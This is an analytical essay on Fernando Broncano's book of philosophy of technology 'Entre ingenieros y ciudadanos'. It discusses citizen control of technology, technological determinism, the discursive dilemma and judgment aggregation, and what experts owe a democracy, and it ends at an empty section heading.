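# Fernando Broncano's "Entre ingenieros y ciudadanos": technology, democracy and citizen control

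## The book and the problem it takes up

*Entre ingenieros y ciudadanos. Filosofía de la técnica para días de democracia* ("Between engineers and citizens. Philosophy of technique for days of democracy") is a book of five essays by the Spanish philosopher Fernando Broncano. Montesinos published it in Barcelona in 2006, when Broncano held a chair in the philosophy of science and technology at Carlos III University in Madrid. The book is about the place of technical knowledge in a democracy, and in particular who should steer technical change that affects everyone but that only a few people understand.

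Two of Broncano's earlier books lead up to it. In *Mundos artificiales* ("Artificial worlds", 2000), a philosophy of technical change, he argued among other things that the search for profit cannot explain technical creativity, because a really new technique changes the options on which people had based their calculations. *Saber en condiciones* (2003), whose title means roughly "knowing properly", is a long treatise on the theory of knowledge that ends in politics. Olivé (2005) reports in *Una epistemología apropiada para la política de la ciencia* that Broncano closes it by calling for an "epistemic social contract", an agreement on who may speak with authority about what is known, and on what terms. Scientific communities would join the pact in exchange for keeping their autonomy. His reason is that nothing natural keeps a system of science going, so a society has to choose to support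 it and could stop. Science mostly produces public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid, and markets do not explain why anyone supplies them. Broncano gave this programme only the last four pages of his final chapter, but he returns to it in the 2006 essays, with technology at the centre.

### Epimetheus's mistake

The fifth essay is titled "Three ways of repairing Epimetheus's mistake". The mistake comes from a story that the sophist Protagoras tells Socrates in Plato's *Protagoras* (320c–322d). Socrates has just pointed out how odd it is that Athenians let a cobbler speak about running the city without asking where he learnt to do it, when in discussions about ships they listen to shipwrights and shout down anybody else, however rich or well born.

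Protagoras answers with a myth. The gods have made the animals and leave two brothers, Prometheus and Epimetheus, to equip them. Epimetheus asks to do the job himself. He gives some species strength and the weaker ones speed. He provides thick hides against the winter and gives many offspring to the animals that others eat. By the time he reaches human beings he has nothing left, so they are naked, barefoot and unarmed. Prometheus comes to inspect the work, steals fire and technical skill from the gods Hephaestus and Athena, and gives them to humans, who can now make houses, clothes and shoes and grow food. But they live scattered, and wild animals kill them. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another and scatter again, because they lack the craft of living together, which Zeus had kept. So Zeus sends Hermes down with justice and a sense of shame. Hermes asks whether to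 distribute these like the other crafts, where one doctor serves many patients. Zeus tells him to give them to everyone, because there can be no cities if only a few have a share.

The gods therefore gave each technical skill to only a few people but gave everyone a sense of justice. As a result, everyone has a claim to be heard on common affairs, though hardly anyone is competent on any given technical matter. Athens could manage this as long as it could leave questions about ships to shipwrights and questions of justice to everyone. But some questions are of both kinds. Whether to build a fleet depends on timber and hulls, and also on who will row, who will pay and what sort of city Athens will become. Broncano's engineers and citizens come into conflict over such questions. "Engineer" here means anyone with specialised technical knowledge, and since engineers are also citizens, the conflict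 can arise within one person.

Broncano departs on one point from Protagoras's myth, in which technique comes first and politics arrives later as a separate gift. He thinks neither came first, because people ("cyborgs", in his word) and their cities have always been partly made of artefacts.

### Technique and technology, agora and assembly

Broncano uses "technique" (*técnica*) to mean any skilled making. Technology, in his account, is narrower and came later. People practise it when they work from a prior design, control that design by scientific methods and answer for it in public.

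This definition depends most on the idea of design, and Broncano (2007) gives some of its history in *Diseños técnicos y capacidades prácticas*. Renaissance engineers drew their machines as pictures, which mainly showed what a device was for. Later draughtsmen drew the machine's components separately. They then applied geometrical methods of projection to each component, so that the drawing held all the spatial information a craftsman needed to make identical copies. Broncano dates the modern language of design to the years between 1650 and 1800 and thinks the industrial revolution would have been impossible without it. Such a drawing is a public object, much as a scientific theory is. Other people can debate and correct it before anyone builds a prototype, although ordinary citizens may never see it or be able to read it.

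The other two terms, *agora* and *ekklesía*, come from Athens. *Dar la palabra*, Broncano's paper on experts in democracy, separates the agora, where public opinion forms through many kinds of communication, from the *ekklesía*, or assembly, where the citizens decide as sovereign. *La dimensión técnica de la política*, his text for a philosophy congress in Medellín that closely follows the book's first essay, instead treats the public sphere and the constituent assembly as two sides of one agora. The first usage is more helpful because it distinguishes influencing a decision from making it.

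The agora matters to Broncano because, following the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, he holds that a topic or an artefact becomes political when people bring it there and examine it. In his view, an unequal relation between people is plain domination until they discuss it in the agora and consent to it. It then becomes a relation of authority, which rests on trust.

### A thesis in two directions

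Broncano's thesis is that a just society needs citizens with technical capacities, and that developing those capacities must be part of the idea of a just society.

For the first half, Broncano starts with the Athenians, who made decisions by talking. Listeners learn a good deal from hearing a speaker in a particular situation, but the speaker has to be there, and the words last only as long as somebody remembers them. Broncano suggests that these limits constrained democracy as it grew more complicated, and he ventures that the resulting unease lay behind the trial of Socrates. The Roman republic relied more on written law. Written constitutions were a further step, since legitimate founders can sign them and a reader such as Aristotle can compare them. Broncano also cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis that the human brain can keep track of social relations in groups of about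 a hundred and fifty. A city is much bigger than that, so it needs records.

Political communities often fail to notice such constraints and suffer as a result. Broncano's example is the Spanish Republic of the 1930s, where he says the old dispute over whether a republic should have a professional army or arm the people contributed to the events that led to defeat. He generalizes from such cases that not every democracy is possible in every technical context.

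In a rival view, Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, divided technologies into authoritarian ones, such as the pyramids, which need a great concentration of power, and democratic ones, such as small farming and the crafts. Broncano replies that societies with little technology and an advanced democracy are hard to find. He acknowledges that this is only an empirical observation, and it is a rather weak one. It depends heavily on what "advanced" means, and classical Athens, which ran its assembly largely on speech, had very little technology by modern standards. The claim that a large and complex democracy needs powerful means of keeping and sharing information is safer, and it is enough for his purpose.

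Technique also depends on politics, so not every technique is possible in every democracy. Feminists of the 1960s popularised the slogan that everything is political, meaning that housework, schooling and sexuality all involve relations that people can judge as just or unjust. Broncano adds that everything is technical too, because every relation of power or authority relies on some technical arrangement. Those relations in turn shape the technologies that a society develops. He writes that decisions about technology used to arise in private and spread through the market, but now depend increasingly on governments and even on the public sphere.

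The second half of the thesis is about justice, and Broncano borrows from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen counts the ability to do what one wants as part of freedom, so someone can lack freedom even when nobody stands in her way. Broncano adds a connection with time. People on the edge of subsistence or under violence live in an endless present, and the first thing they lose is the capacity to want a different life. Technology can give them a future, meaning a range of things they could do. If justice is about freedom, and freedom includes ability, then who has which technical capacities is a question of justice.

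This argument has a gap, though. "Technical capacities" can mean what technique allows a person to do, like drinking clean water or travelling to work, or it can mean the ability to judge technical choices. Sen's reasoning most directly supports the first meaning, which benevolent engineers could satisfy by piping clean water to people who do not know how the waterworks function and have no say in where the pipes go. Broncano also needs the second meaning to reach a democratic conclusion. He gets it from the other half of his thesis, which holds that a choice about pipes is also a choice about the city and therefore belongs to everyone.

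### The five essays and the contract behind them

Broncano sets out this mutual dependence of technique and democracy in the first essay. The second, "Other worlds are possible", is about the future. Technologists imagine worlds and make some of them real. Broncano asks what norms should govern that work, given that people want both novelty and control from technology but can seldom have both in full.

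In the third essay, he approaches novelty through design. Its Spanish title plays on *diseño* (design) and *designio* (a purpose or plan), reflecting his argument that anyone who plans things that do not yet exist is already helping to plan the city. In the fourth, "The myth of the machine and technical agency", he turns to control and asks whether people can still get from their machines what they set out to get. His article *La agencia técnica* (Broncano, 2005) closely parallels this essay, and one of its footnotes refers to it as a chapter. In the article, he concedes to the pessimists that actions usually have unwanted consequences and almost never succeed completely. But he thinks the pessimists have the wrong picture of control, because they imagine a mind outside the world giving it orders.

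In the fifth essay, Broncano returns to Epimetheus and considers what place expert knowledge should have in the public sphere. The three repairs in its title are three models of how science and society should deal with each other, and he finds that each has too serious drawbacks in its pure form.

A republican wish underlies all five essays: that citizens govern themselves under rules they have made. Broncano wants a social contract about science and technology that comes before any particular policy. Citizens would settle what it is to be an expert in their city, and what well-ordered science and technique look like in a well-ordered society. Only then could they properly express a preference for one public policy over another. This priority makes better sense as an order of justification than as an order in time, since no country stops deciding about power stations and vaccines until it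 has agreed on the role of experts. When a government defends a policy by pointing to its experts, citizens can ask what entitles those experts to be believed, and the contract is supposed to supply the answer.

### What a reviewer made of it

Rebolledo (2013), in a review also titled *Entre ingenieros y ciudadanos*, warmly recommends the essays and finds their arguments apt and well informed by several disciplines. In Rebolledo's reading, the philosopher of technique stands between engineers and citizens and helps others understand what lies between the natural and the artificial, whether or not he favours new devices. She quotes Broncano's description of the field as "a way of thinking about what we are", rather than a way of thinking about tools.

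The reviewer also remarks, without meaning it as a complaint, that Broncano does not try to resolve the conflicts he describes. She explains that historical experience is contradictory, since people have experienced technique both as a threat of catastrophe and as a promise of perfect solutions. In her view, technique neither saves nor condemns. Elsewhere she is more hopeful than the book and believes good design lets citizens and technology coexist peacefully. This is hard to reconcile with Broncano, who calls his philosophy of technique "tragic" and expects the tension between expert and citizen to last.

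Her remark about the unresolved conflicts is accurate, and a reader looking for a policy will consider the lack of resolution a fault. Broncano would probably accept the description. In *Dar la palabra*, he looks back at the three models of the fifth essay and writes that he does not believe in a simple or single way around these tensions. He proposes starting with some necessary conditions and thinks the most important is a clear account of what experts are responsible for.

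## What it means for citizens to control technology

Deciding what experts are responsible for requires some idea of what everyone else should do. Most citizens do not understand the technologies they live with, so it is not obvious how they could control them. Broncano develops an answer over the first four essays, starting with his own glasses, an example far removed from politics.

### People and cities made of artefacts

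In *La dimensión técnica de la política y la dimensión política*, Broncano writes that he notices his glasses only when he takes them off, and that the same is true of his hearing aids, which amplify the high frequencies he hears badly. He treats both as ordinary examples of what the philosopher Andy Clark described in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). In Clark's account, the human brain is so plastic that it builds the stable parts of its surroundings into its own routines, until the line between inside and outside stops being useful. Learning to read at the age of five is a deeper change than any hearing aid. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960 for a hybrid of human and machine that could travel in space, and the theorist Donna Haraway later made it a metaphor for mixed identities. Broncano uses the word literally and applies it to everybody. In *In media res*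 (2008), he gives an evolutionary version of the idea, in which humans evolved together with an artificial environment that favoured traits such as language, morality and rational agency, and people with those traits went on changing that environment.

It is plausible that people are partly made of artefacts, and if so, technology matters to who they are. But this leaves open the political question of who controls the technology. A hearing aid, for example, can be part of its wearer while the manufacturer decides how it filters sound.

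Broncano also describes cities as technical systems. Walls order space by creating an inside and an outside, and they turned villagers into citizens by giving them a place worth preserving. Writing orders time, because it lets a city keep its laws and remember its dead. Both began in clay, as bricks and tablets. The calendar came next, and rulers could not have collected taxes without it. In the fourteenth century, towns put mechanical clocks where everyone could see them, and the guilds began to ask for pay by the hour instead of by the piece. The clock therefore helped people coordinate their work and changed what they could bargain about.

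Broncano argues that not every democracy is possible in every technical context, and Athens illustrates this. Its assembly had to coordinate what thousands of people thought, and it did so mostly by speech, so rhetoric became the most important civic technique. The hill where the assembly met held roughly six thousand of perhaps thirty thousand citizens. Someone who lived a day's walk away, or who could not hear, took no part in that day's decision. An Athens with ten times as many citizens could not have governed itself this way, however democratic its people were.

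The Athenians seem to have noticed the problem. In 403 BC, four years before the trial of Socrates, they forbade magistrates to apply unwritten laws. They timed court speeches with water clocks, and in the following century they picked jurors with a slotted stone machine that made the draw hard to rig. These measures support Broncano's principle better than his picture of an oral city does.

### Does a city need writing?

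Some of the evidence behind this account is weak. Broncano relies on Robin Dunbar's figure of 150, which Dunbar reached by fitting a line to brain size and group size in other primates and extending it to humans. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the exercise in *"Dunbar's number" deconstructed*, using different datasets and statistical methods. Their Bayesian methods gave average group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals running from 4 to 520, and generalised least squares gave averages of 16 to 42, with intervals from 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human groups in this way. Broncano doesn't need the number, though, because nobody knows thirty thousand people personally, whatever the exact limit is.

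His claim about writing is harder to defend. He says that without writing there is no memory and without memory no city, and that oral cultures can hand down laws only as proverbs. Yet in a footnote he praises the Inca empire for its efficient central government, which he credits to astronomers who kept the calendar at Machu Picchu. Archaeologists now mostly think Machu Picchu was a royal estate. The Incas had no writing in the usual sense and kept their accounts on knotted cords. Around 4000 BC, before anyone in Mesopotamia wrote on clay, farmers of the Trypillia culture in what is now Ukraine built settlements that eventually covered as much as three hundred hectares. Archaeologists disagree about whether the largest held a few thousand people or well over ten thousand, and about whether they count as cities. In medieval Iceland, an official recited a third of the laws from memory at the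 assembly each summer, and the country relied on this practice for almost two centuries before anyone wrote the laws down.

Iceland is also relevant to Broncano's reply to Mumford that advanced democracies with little technology are hard to find. Another relevant case is the Haudenosaunee league in north-eastern America. Its council of chiefs from several nations decided by consensus and recorded agreements in belts of shell beads. Neither society was a democracy in the modern sense. In Iceland the chieftains had most of the say, and among the Haudenosaunee the senior women of certain clans chose the chiefs. Still, both governed large territories by discussion with very simple technology, so Broncano's reply is too hasty.

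After these counterexamples, the claim holds only for records in general. Broncano could easily accept that, since he lists beads on a string among the devices that extend human memory. The counterexamples even help him against Mumford, who divides technologies into two political kinds. An emperor's government kept records with cords and a league of councils kept them with beads, so simple record-keeping did not decide which kind of government people would have.

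### Steering and the division of labour

Broncano understands control as a way of acting in which people adjust their intention in response to the results, while preserving their main aim. His example is a ship's pilot who has a route in mind, checks the stars, compass or GPS, moves the rudder when the ship has drifted, and then checks again. Cybernetics takes its name from *kybernetes*, the Greek word for such a pilot.

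In *La agencia técnica*, Broncano adds a mechanical example, the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engine. Two balls spin with the engine's shaft. When the shaft turns faster, they swing outwards and a linkage starts to close the steam valve, so the engine slows down again. The governor controls only the engine's speed, just as a thermostat controls only a room's temperature. Broncano concludes that people never control whole systems, only the properties they care about, and that by choosing a property to preserve they treat it as a value.

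Broncano's central thesis is that control of technology cannot be divided into a technical part and a reflective part. A person who corrects a technology's course judges what matters and works out what to do about it in the same act. Engineers therefore cannot keep for themselves the job of deciding how to direct it and leave questions of value to everyone else.

Broncano's examples do not fully support his conclusion. A householder can set a thermostat to twenty degrees without knowing how it works, and the engineer who built it need not know what temperature anyone prefers. Even the pilot usually steers for a port someone else has chosen. When people know what they want and will go on wanting it, this division of labour between choosing goals and achieving them works well.

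*Diseños técnicos y capacidades prácticas* contains a better argument. People often cannot form an aim until they have some idea of the means. Broncano says that nobody could demand a different balance between working time and leisure until work had become wage labour. The contraceptive pill opened up futures to which societies had to respond with new values. In cases like these, citizens cannot settle all their aims before the engineers begin, because the engineers' work will change those aims. The thesis is therefore true of new and far-reaching technologies, which are the ones people argue about, but mostly false of familiar technologies with limited effects, such as thermostats.

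In *La democracia tecnológica*, Quintanilla (2002), another Spanish philosopher, separates technical problems from political ones, which Broncano refuses to do. He wants every citizen to have a right to take part in the design, evaluation and control of technology, including decisions about what society should be able to do in the future. In return, he asks citizens not to make a problem political when it has a sound technical solution, since people settle technical disputes by calculating and political ones by negotiating. This rule is sensible as long as everyone agrees on what to calculate. Broncano points out that a community choosing between sources of energy may prefer a less efficient one because it does less ecological harm, and the community cannot settle that choice by calculating efficiency.

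Broncano and Quintanilla also disagree about what makes a technology good to live with. Broncano would like a city to bring its technical constraints into view, rearrange them and then let them become as transparent as a contact lens. Quintanilla objects to this transparency because he thinks that the easier a device is to use, the less its user understands it, and that contented users are badly placed to control technology. This is a serious objection to Broncano's proposal, which depends on citizens noticing when a technology no longer suits them.

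### From power to authority

If control belongs to everyone, it is hard to see what entitles a particular engineer to make a decision. Broncano begins by distinguishing three meanings of "power": the ability to do something; domination, in which one person controls another by threats and discipline; and authority, in which people knowingly hand over some control to a person they trust. A bus driver has authority over the passengers, who could hold a meeting and replace the driver if they lost confidence. Such authority covers only one activity, so students who let a teacher teach them do not give the teacher the right to run their lives.

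Technical ability differs from both domination and authority. A doctor and a shaman may have the same hold over frightened patients, but whether their treatments work depends on what each can do to the disease. Broncano insists on this distinction against theorists who see technique only as social power.

For Broncano, domination can become authority in the agora, where people bring relations into the open, along with the interests and claims to legitimacy behind them, and where they also make rules and found institutions. His claim that an unequal relation is plain domination until this happens is too strong even for his own example of a bus driver, since hardly any passengers have ever debated the driver's authority. The driver's position is legitimate because passengers could raise the matter and something would happen if they did. This condition can be hard to meet. A passenger who distrusts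 the driver can get off at the next stop, but a family living beside a chemical plant may not be able to move, and they remain dominated if public debate cannot change how the plant operates.

Broncano wants citizens to control technology in a similar way to how a democracy controls its courts, without voting on everything. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend wanted everyone to have the same say over science, and *Diseños técnicos y capacidades prácticas* responds with the example of the courts. If the public voted on how to apply the law in each case, the procedure would be democratic, but there would soon be no justice. Courts work because they have their own experts, who have some autonomy under the constitution but remain under democratic control, and because it is clear who decides what.

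Broncano doubted that the internet could serve as an agora. His colleague Javier Echeverría had called the networked world "Telépolis", a city at a distance. Broncano replied that it was not yet a city. He argued that it stored enormous amounts of data but had no shared memory, that information spread through it like an epidemic rather than by persuasion, and that there was power in it but no authority.

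### The future as a set of options

Citizen control would mean little if technologies fixed the course of history by themselves, as technological determinists believe. In Broncano's paraphrase of Marx, the watermill brought feudalism and the steam mill brought capitalism. Hopeful determinists expect each invention to bring progress, but Broncano answers that many inventions that promised a perfect future have ended up in rubbish dumps. Fearful determinists picture humanity on a raft in the rapids, barely able to steer. He thinks both camps suffer from a dread of responsibility, because if the future is open, the living have to answer for it. He also suspects that announcements of progress often serve to bypass public debate. For instance, news reports presented cloning as inevitable when people could have been discussing what they wanted from it.

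In a passage Broncano quotes, Mumford gives a sweeping and fearful account of technology. The scientists of the astronomical revolution first left themselves out of their picture of the world, the automated factory then left out the worker, and in the end humanity would lose any meaningful relation to nature or to its own history. Broncano replies that Mumford and other pessimists of the time, such as Martin Heidegger, made their prophecies while Norbert Wiener was founding cybernetics. Modern philosophy had taken its idea of a machine from clockwork, which repeats itself and cannot adjust. People who think of technology this way will naturally see it as a rigid force that crushes whatever is alive.

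In *Diseños técnicos y capacidades prácticas* he argues more bluntly that one can believe in determinism or in democracy but not both, because determinism leaves democratic demands with no effect. He accuses the American philosopher Langdon Winner of wanting both. The inconsistency may be real, but it is only a reason to hope that determinism is false, not evidence that it is. The history of the bicycle is better evidence. Broncano cites the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's finding that two groups of riders used bicycles in different ways and so pushed their design in two directions. If users can do that, the first design did not determine later ones. Broncano also grants that existing artefacts limit future designs, so he disagrees only in degree with a moderate determinist, who says just that some paths are very hard to leave.

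In *Possibilism in Technology*, Monterroza-Rios calls the alternative "possibilism" and presents it as a Spanish-speaking answer to determinism. Broncano reaches it by narrowing down the possible futures. The laws of nature allow a very large number of states of the world. People can imagine some of these, and want some of the ones they imagine. Public discussion of values then rules out those that nobody may legitimately pursue. A remaining future is pragmatically possible if people have a workable plan for it and the skills and tools to carry it out. A technical possibility is always a possibility for someone with particular abilities, unlike the possibilities described by science, which don't depend on the observer.

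People can also miss a possibility that is open to them. Broncano's example is steam power in ancient Alexandria, where engineers built steam devices but the public saw them only as toys. The example is doubtful because a useful steam engine needs strong boilers and accurately made cylinders, which the Alexandrians probably could not have produced. If so, steam power was not pragmatically possible for them in Broncano's sense. When a society fails to adopt a technology, it is often hard to tell whether it lacked the imagination or the means, and citizens comparing possible futures face the same uncertainty in advance.

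### Design between novelty and control

Broncano regards design as a political activity because designing something makes possibilities definite. He describes a design as a plan that breaks a large goal into smaller ones until known procedures can achieve each of them. The goals compete. A safer machine may cost more or run less efficiently, and the best design may not be the one that sells. Whoever settles these conflicts decides how safe the product will be for other people, usually long before they see it.

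Broncano wants users involved early in design, because a designer who guesses wrongly about how people live will produce a toy. He compares good design to dancing a tango, in which each partner adjusts to the other. Some firms and researchers had already tried designing with users. Broncano supports this but does not think it is enough, because large technologies affect people who will never use them, including people not yet born. He wants a permanent public institution to deliberate on the alternatives for these technologies. He does not say who would sit on it or what it could forbid.

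Such a body would have to weigh novelty, which brings both possibilities and risk, against control, which keeps what people already value. Broncano thinks that no formula balances them and that boldness can be as irrational as fear. He says that people overestimate the chance of what they hope for or dread, and stop wanting what looks hard to get. Engineers are as prone to this as anyone else, including those who believe they are above it. He adds that the forecasting techniques trusted by optimists in the 1960s have repeatedly failed, so the argument over a technology has moved from whether a risk is acceptable to who should estimate it. He accepts a role for precaution but objects to making it the only political principle for technology, as happens when people think of technical progress purely as novelty.

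### When effects outrun foresight

The hardest objection to all this is that modern technology may result less from what anyone does than from the accumulation of its own procedures. Millions of people each take a small, reasonable step, and nobody can trace the combined effects back to a person who intended or could have foreseen them. If so, it makes little sense to say that anyone controls the process or is responsible for it.

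Broncano concedes most of the facts behind this objection. He says that a set of actions can be individually rational but irrational together, and that in the largest technical systems engineers control every part very closely without controlling how the parts combine. But he gives the same answer he gives the pessimists, that only a mind commanding the world from outside would have to count every surprise as a loss of control. If control means preserving properties, its purpose is to handle surprises, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room's temperature steady without forecasting the weather.

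This answers part of the objection, because control does not require foresight. The history of the ozone layer supports Broncano on this point. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases could destroy ozone, in 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of it over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. Nobody had planned the damage, but people identified a property they wanted to preserve, measured it and acted without having to work out each refrigerator owner's share of the blame.

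But a feedback loop needs a sensor, a way of acting on what the sensor detects, and enough time to act. When effects accumulate, any of the three can fail. For more than forty years nobody checked what the gases did to ozone. Scientists have tracked the concentration of carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, but emissions have kept rising because no one has been able to make a lasting correction. Broncano describes what control would be in such a case but doesn't show that anybody has it. His account is also harder to defend because at one point he defines control of an action as getting what one seeks and only that. Since he admits that this almost never happens, he needs to treat control as a matter of degree.

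In *Diseños técnicos y capacidades prácticas*, Broncano writes that people are responsible for what they freely decide, including the unwanted consequences. This principle works when a decision has an identifiable author, but much less well when millions of people contribute to an outcome. His theory is better suited to assigning responsibility for what happens next, including who monitors the property that matters and who must act when it starts to drift. A society can assign these duties in advance even when it cannot say who caused the harm. Most of them will fall to people with specialised knowledge, whose judgement other citizens will have to trust.

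## What experts may do in a democracy

Broncano takes up this trust in *Dar la palabra*, written in about 2006, and first explains how people lost it. Modern states asked citizens to contribute to common goods whose benefits might take years to arrive, and promised that research would eventually produce enough for everyone. Empires had promised conquest for the same purpose. From the 1960s onwards, accidents and pollution led many people to see science as a source of harm, and many of them also felt that democracy had failed to deliver equality. Broncano treats these as one complaint. If an expert's word no longer settles a public argument, a democracy needs to explain better why anyone should listen to experts.

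Broncano looks for that account in deliberative democracy, where a decision needs both a majority and reasons that its supporters can defend in public. The majority can favor one option while the reasons support another, and experts supply many of those reasons.

### Three models and their prices

In the paper, Broncano applies the three models from the book's fifth essay to expert advice and puts a price on each.

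On the eve of the Second World War, the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted political authorities to plan all of science, much as the Soviet Union planned its economy. The drawback is authoritarianism, because the planners' reasons outweigh everyone else's. The chemist Michael Polanyi answered Bernal with a "republic of science", in which scientists govern themselves and persuade citizens to accept their results. The drawback here is an aristocracy of knowledge that can easily become rule by experts. Paul Feyerabend, in the spirit of 1968, wanted people to vote on every line of research and even on how much weight a reason should carry. Broncano thinks such votes would probably produce inconsistent decisions, and that a democracy deciding this way would break even more of its promises.

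These portraits are simplified, and some are fairer than others. Bernal did admire Soviet planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939), but he wanted scientists to do much of the planning themselves and to run their laboratories more democratically. Still, the danger was real, as Bernal showed when he later defended Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose rejection of genetics became official doctrine under Stalin.

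In his 1962 essay on the republic of science, Polanyi compares researchers to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each adjusts to the pieces the others have just placed, and a supervisor who planned every move would only slow them down. This argument is about how to organise research, and it does not imply that scientists should decide public policy. The charge of technocracy is therefore more about what Polanyi's model might lead to than about what he proposed.

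The portrait of Feyerabend is the least fair. In *Science in a Free Society* (1978), he wanted elected committees of laypeople to supervise science, on the model of a jury trial, in which experts testify, lawyers question them and ordinary people decide. Broncano's own solution looks rather similar. The main difference is that Feyerabend's jurors may set the experts' testimony aside, whereas Broncano's assembly treats it as fact.

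Broncano uses the models mainly to mark the extremes, and he thinks each is partly right. A society may set priorities for research, expert communities need some special standing on questions of knowledge, and citizens have a right to take part in decisions about science.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Broncano uses the discursive dilemma to show that a group's vote on a conclusion can conflict with its votes on the reasons for it. In it, three people must decide whether to accept a conclusion that holds only if two pieces of evidence are both sound.

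| | Evidence 1 | Evidence 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (A and C) | yes (A and B) | no (B and C) |

Each person is consistent. B and C reject the conclusion because each doubts one piece of evidence. But a majority accepts each piece, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Broncano says this is not unusual in Spanish competitive examinations for university posts, where a board can turn down a candidate whom most members consider excellent in teaching and most consider excellent in research.

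The group could vote only on the conclusion, which gives "no", or vote on the evidence and infer the conclusion, which gives "yes". Broncano associates the first procedure with the radical liberal, who considers reasons a private matter, and the second with the pure deliberative democrat.

Broncano understates the liberal's case. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, which he cites, List imagines legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat but for different reasons. Declaring that they were protecting God's creation might offend an atheist who would gladly have voted to protect the habitat. If the legislators voted on each reason separately, majorities might reject them all, leaving no agreed reason for a policy that every legislator supports.

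It is also doubtful that a deliberative democrat has to vote on the premises. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the deliberative ideal is ambiguous. Citizens could debate the premises together and then each vote on the conclusion. Broncano prefers the reading that gives experts a central place, because their knowledge enters a decision through its premises.

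### What the impossibility theorem requires

Broncano is unwilling to give up any of three conditions that apparently cannot all hold: every reason is admissible, every vote counts equally, and the reasons behind a decision are coherent. He likens this conflict to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable demands.

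There is a theorem about judgements too, but its conditions are different. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, consider any rule that turns individual judgements on connected propositions into a set of judgements for the group. They ask three things of the rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual opinions, provided that each person's own opinions are complete and logically coherent.
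- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the people swap places.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what individuals think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They prove that no such rule always gives the group a complete, consistent set of judgements that includes whatever follows from them.

Broncano's table proves this for three people. Exactly two of them accept evidence 1, two accept evidence 2, and two deny the conclusion. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on how many people support it, and in the same way for every proposition. The group must therefore accept all three of these judgements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must affirm the conclusion, since it has refused to deny it. But the conclusion implies evidence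 1, which the group has rejected. This holds whether the rule requires a majority, unanimity or anything else.

Broncano's condition of equal votes corresponds to anonymity, and his condition of coherence corresponds to the demand for a consistent group judgement. His pluralism only resembles universal domain, which is about the combinations of opinions a rule must handle, not the reasons people may give. He has no condition like systematicity, and without it his three conditions are compatible. If the group takes a majority vote on each piece of evidence and deduces the conclusion, everyone's vote counts equally, nobody has to change an opinion, and the result is coherent.

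List and Pettit call this the priority strategy. In their example, three employees of a worker-owned company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so a majority accepts each point and the procedure commits the company to a sacrifice that every employee opposes. Broncano could add that somebody has to draw up the list of premises, and that a person whose reason is not on it has lost some of her freedom to argue. This is a good objection to voting on premises, but it does not follow from the theorem.

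List and Pettit describe other ways to resolve the conflict. A group can give one person the authority to settle it, but this violates anonymity. The conflict can also disappear if the members' opinions converge enough. This happens, for example, when the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who say "yes" are all on one side of those who say "no". With an odd number of people, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are coherent.

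Broncano refuses to give experts extra votes. Spanish universities have sometimes weighted votes for rector by sector, but he thinks that doing the same in decisions about technology would make people trust experts even less. He proposes instead to limit pluralism by giving expert testimony more weight than other reasons. In List and Pettit's terms, he relies on convergence. If everyone accepts the experts' word about the evidence, there are no conflicting majorities on it.

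### How an expert's word becomes evidence

Ideally, under this proposal, everyone who takes part in a decision has the same evidence. They may still decide differently because they interpret the evidence differently or care about different things, but they don't depend on one another to know the facts. The division of labour makes this impossible in a complex society. In *Epistemología social y consenso en la ciencia* (1999), Broncano had already described how scientists rely on one another in their everyday work, so an expert in one field is a layperson in most others.

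Broncano calls the resulting position epistemic dependence. His simplest example is a person who cannot see and asks someone else at an airport to read the departures screen. Some experts, such as detectives and journalists, mainly find evidence that others could understand for themselves. Scientists and engineers also interpret the evidence, using skills that the listener lacks. The argument below uses "citizen" and "expert" in place of Broncano's letters A and B, which he swaps partway through.

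1. The citizen cannot reach the evidence and asks the expert.
2. The expert accepts the request, thereby acknowledging that she knows more, and can no longer respond as just another participant in the debate.
3. The expert makes an assertion. Following the American philosopher Richard Moran, Broncano holds that this act is like a promise: she gives her word that things are so.
4. The assembly treats the assertion as evidence, on a par with a fact it could have checked.
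5. The expert becomes answerable for what she said and cannot later call it merely her opinion.
6. The assembly decides.

In the third step, Broncano explains why trusting an expert differs from trusting an instrument. A driver whose car breaks down is angry, but a person whose adviser has lied to him feels betrayed, because the adviser knew he was relying on her. Broncano is therefore wary of theories that reduce trust to a calculation of how often someone has been right.

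An expert's assurance is only partly like a promise. Someone who promises to repay a loan can usually keep the promise, but a geologist cannot make a hillside stable by vouching for it. The geologist can promise only to be honest and careful. Broncano distinguishes deceit, which breaks the promise, from error, which can happen to anyone, but he says little about carelessness.

A theory of what experts owe the public needs a standard of care as well as a rule against lying, as a case from the Italian city of L'Aquila shows. In 2009, a few days before an earthquake killed about three hundred people there, a civil protection official who had trained as an engineer told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the recent tremors were releasing energy. The issue was carelessness, since he may well have believed what he said. A court convicted him and six experts of manslaughter.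 On appeal, the judges acquitted the six and upheld his conviction, but shortened his sentence.

The condition that the assembly must have asked for the testimony is also a problem. Nobody asked the two chemists to warn about the ozone layer. Such warnings are among the most useful things experts do, and an assembly that waits until it knows what to ask will miss some of them. Broncano recognises that experts also shape a society's background beliefs through education and innovation, but he does not say what an assembly owes an expert who speaks up uninvited.

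### Signals and filters

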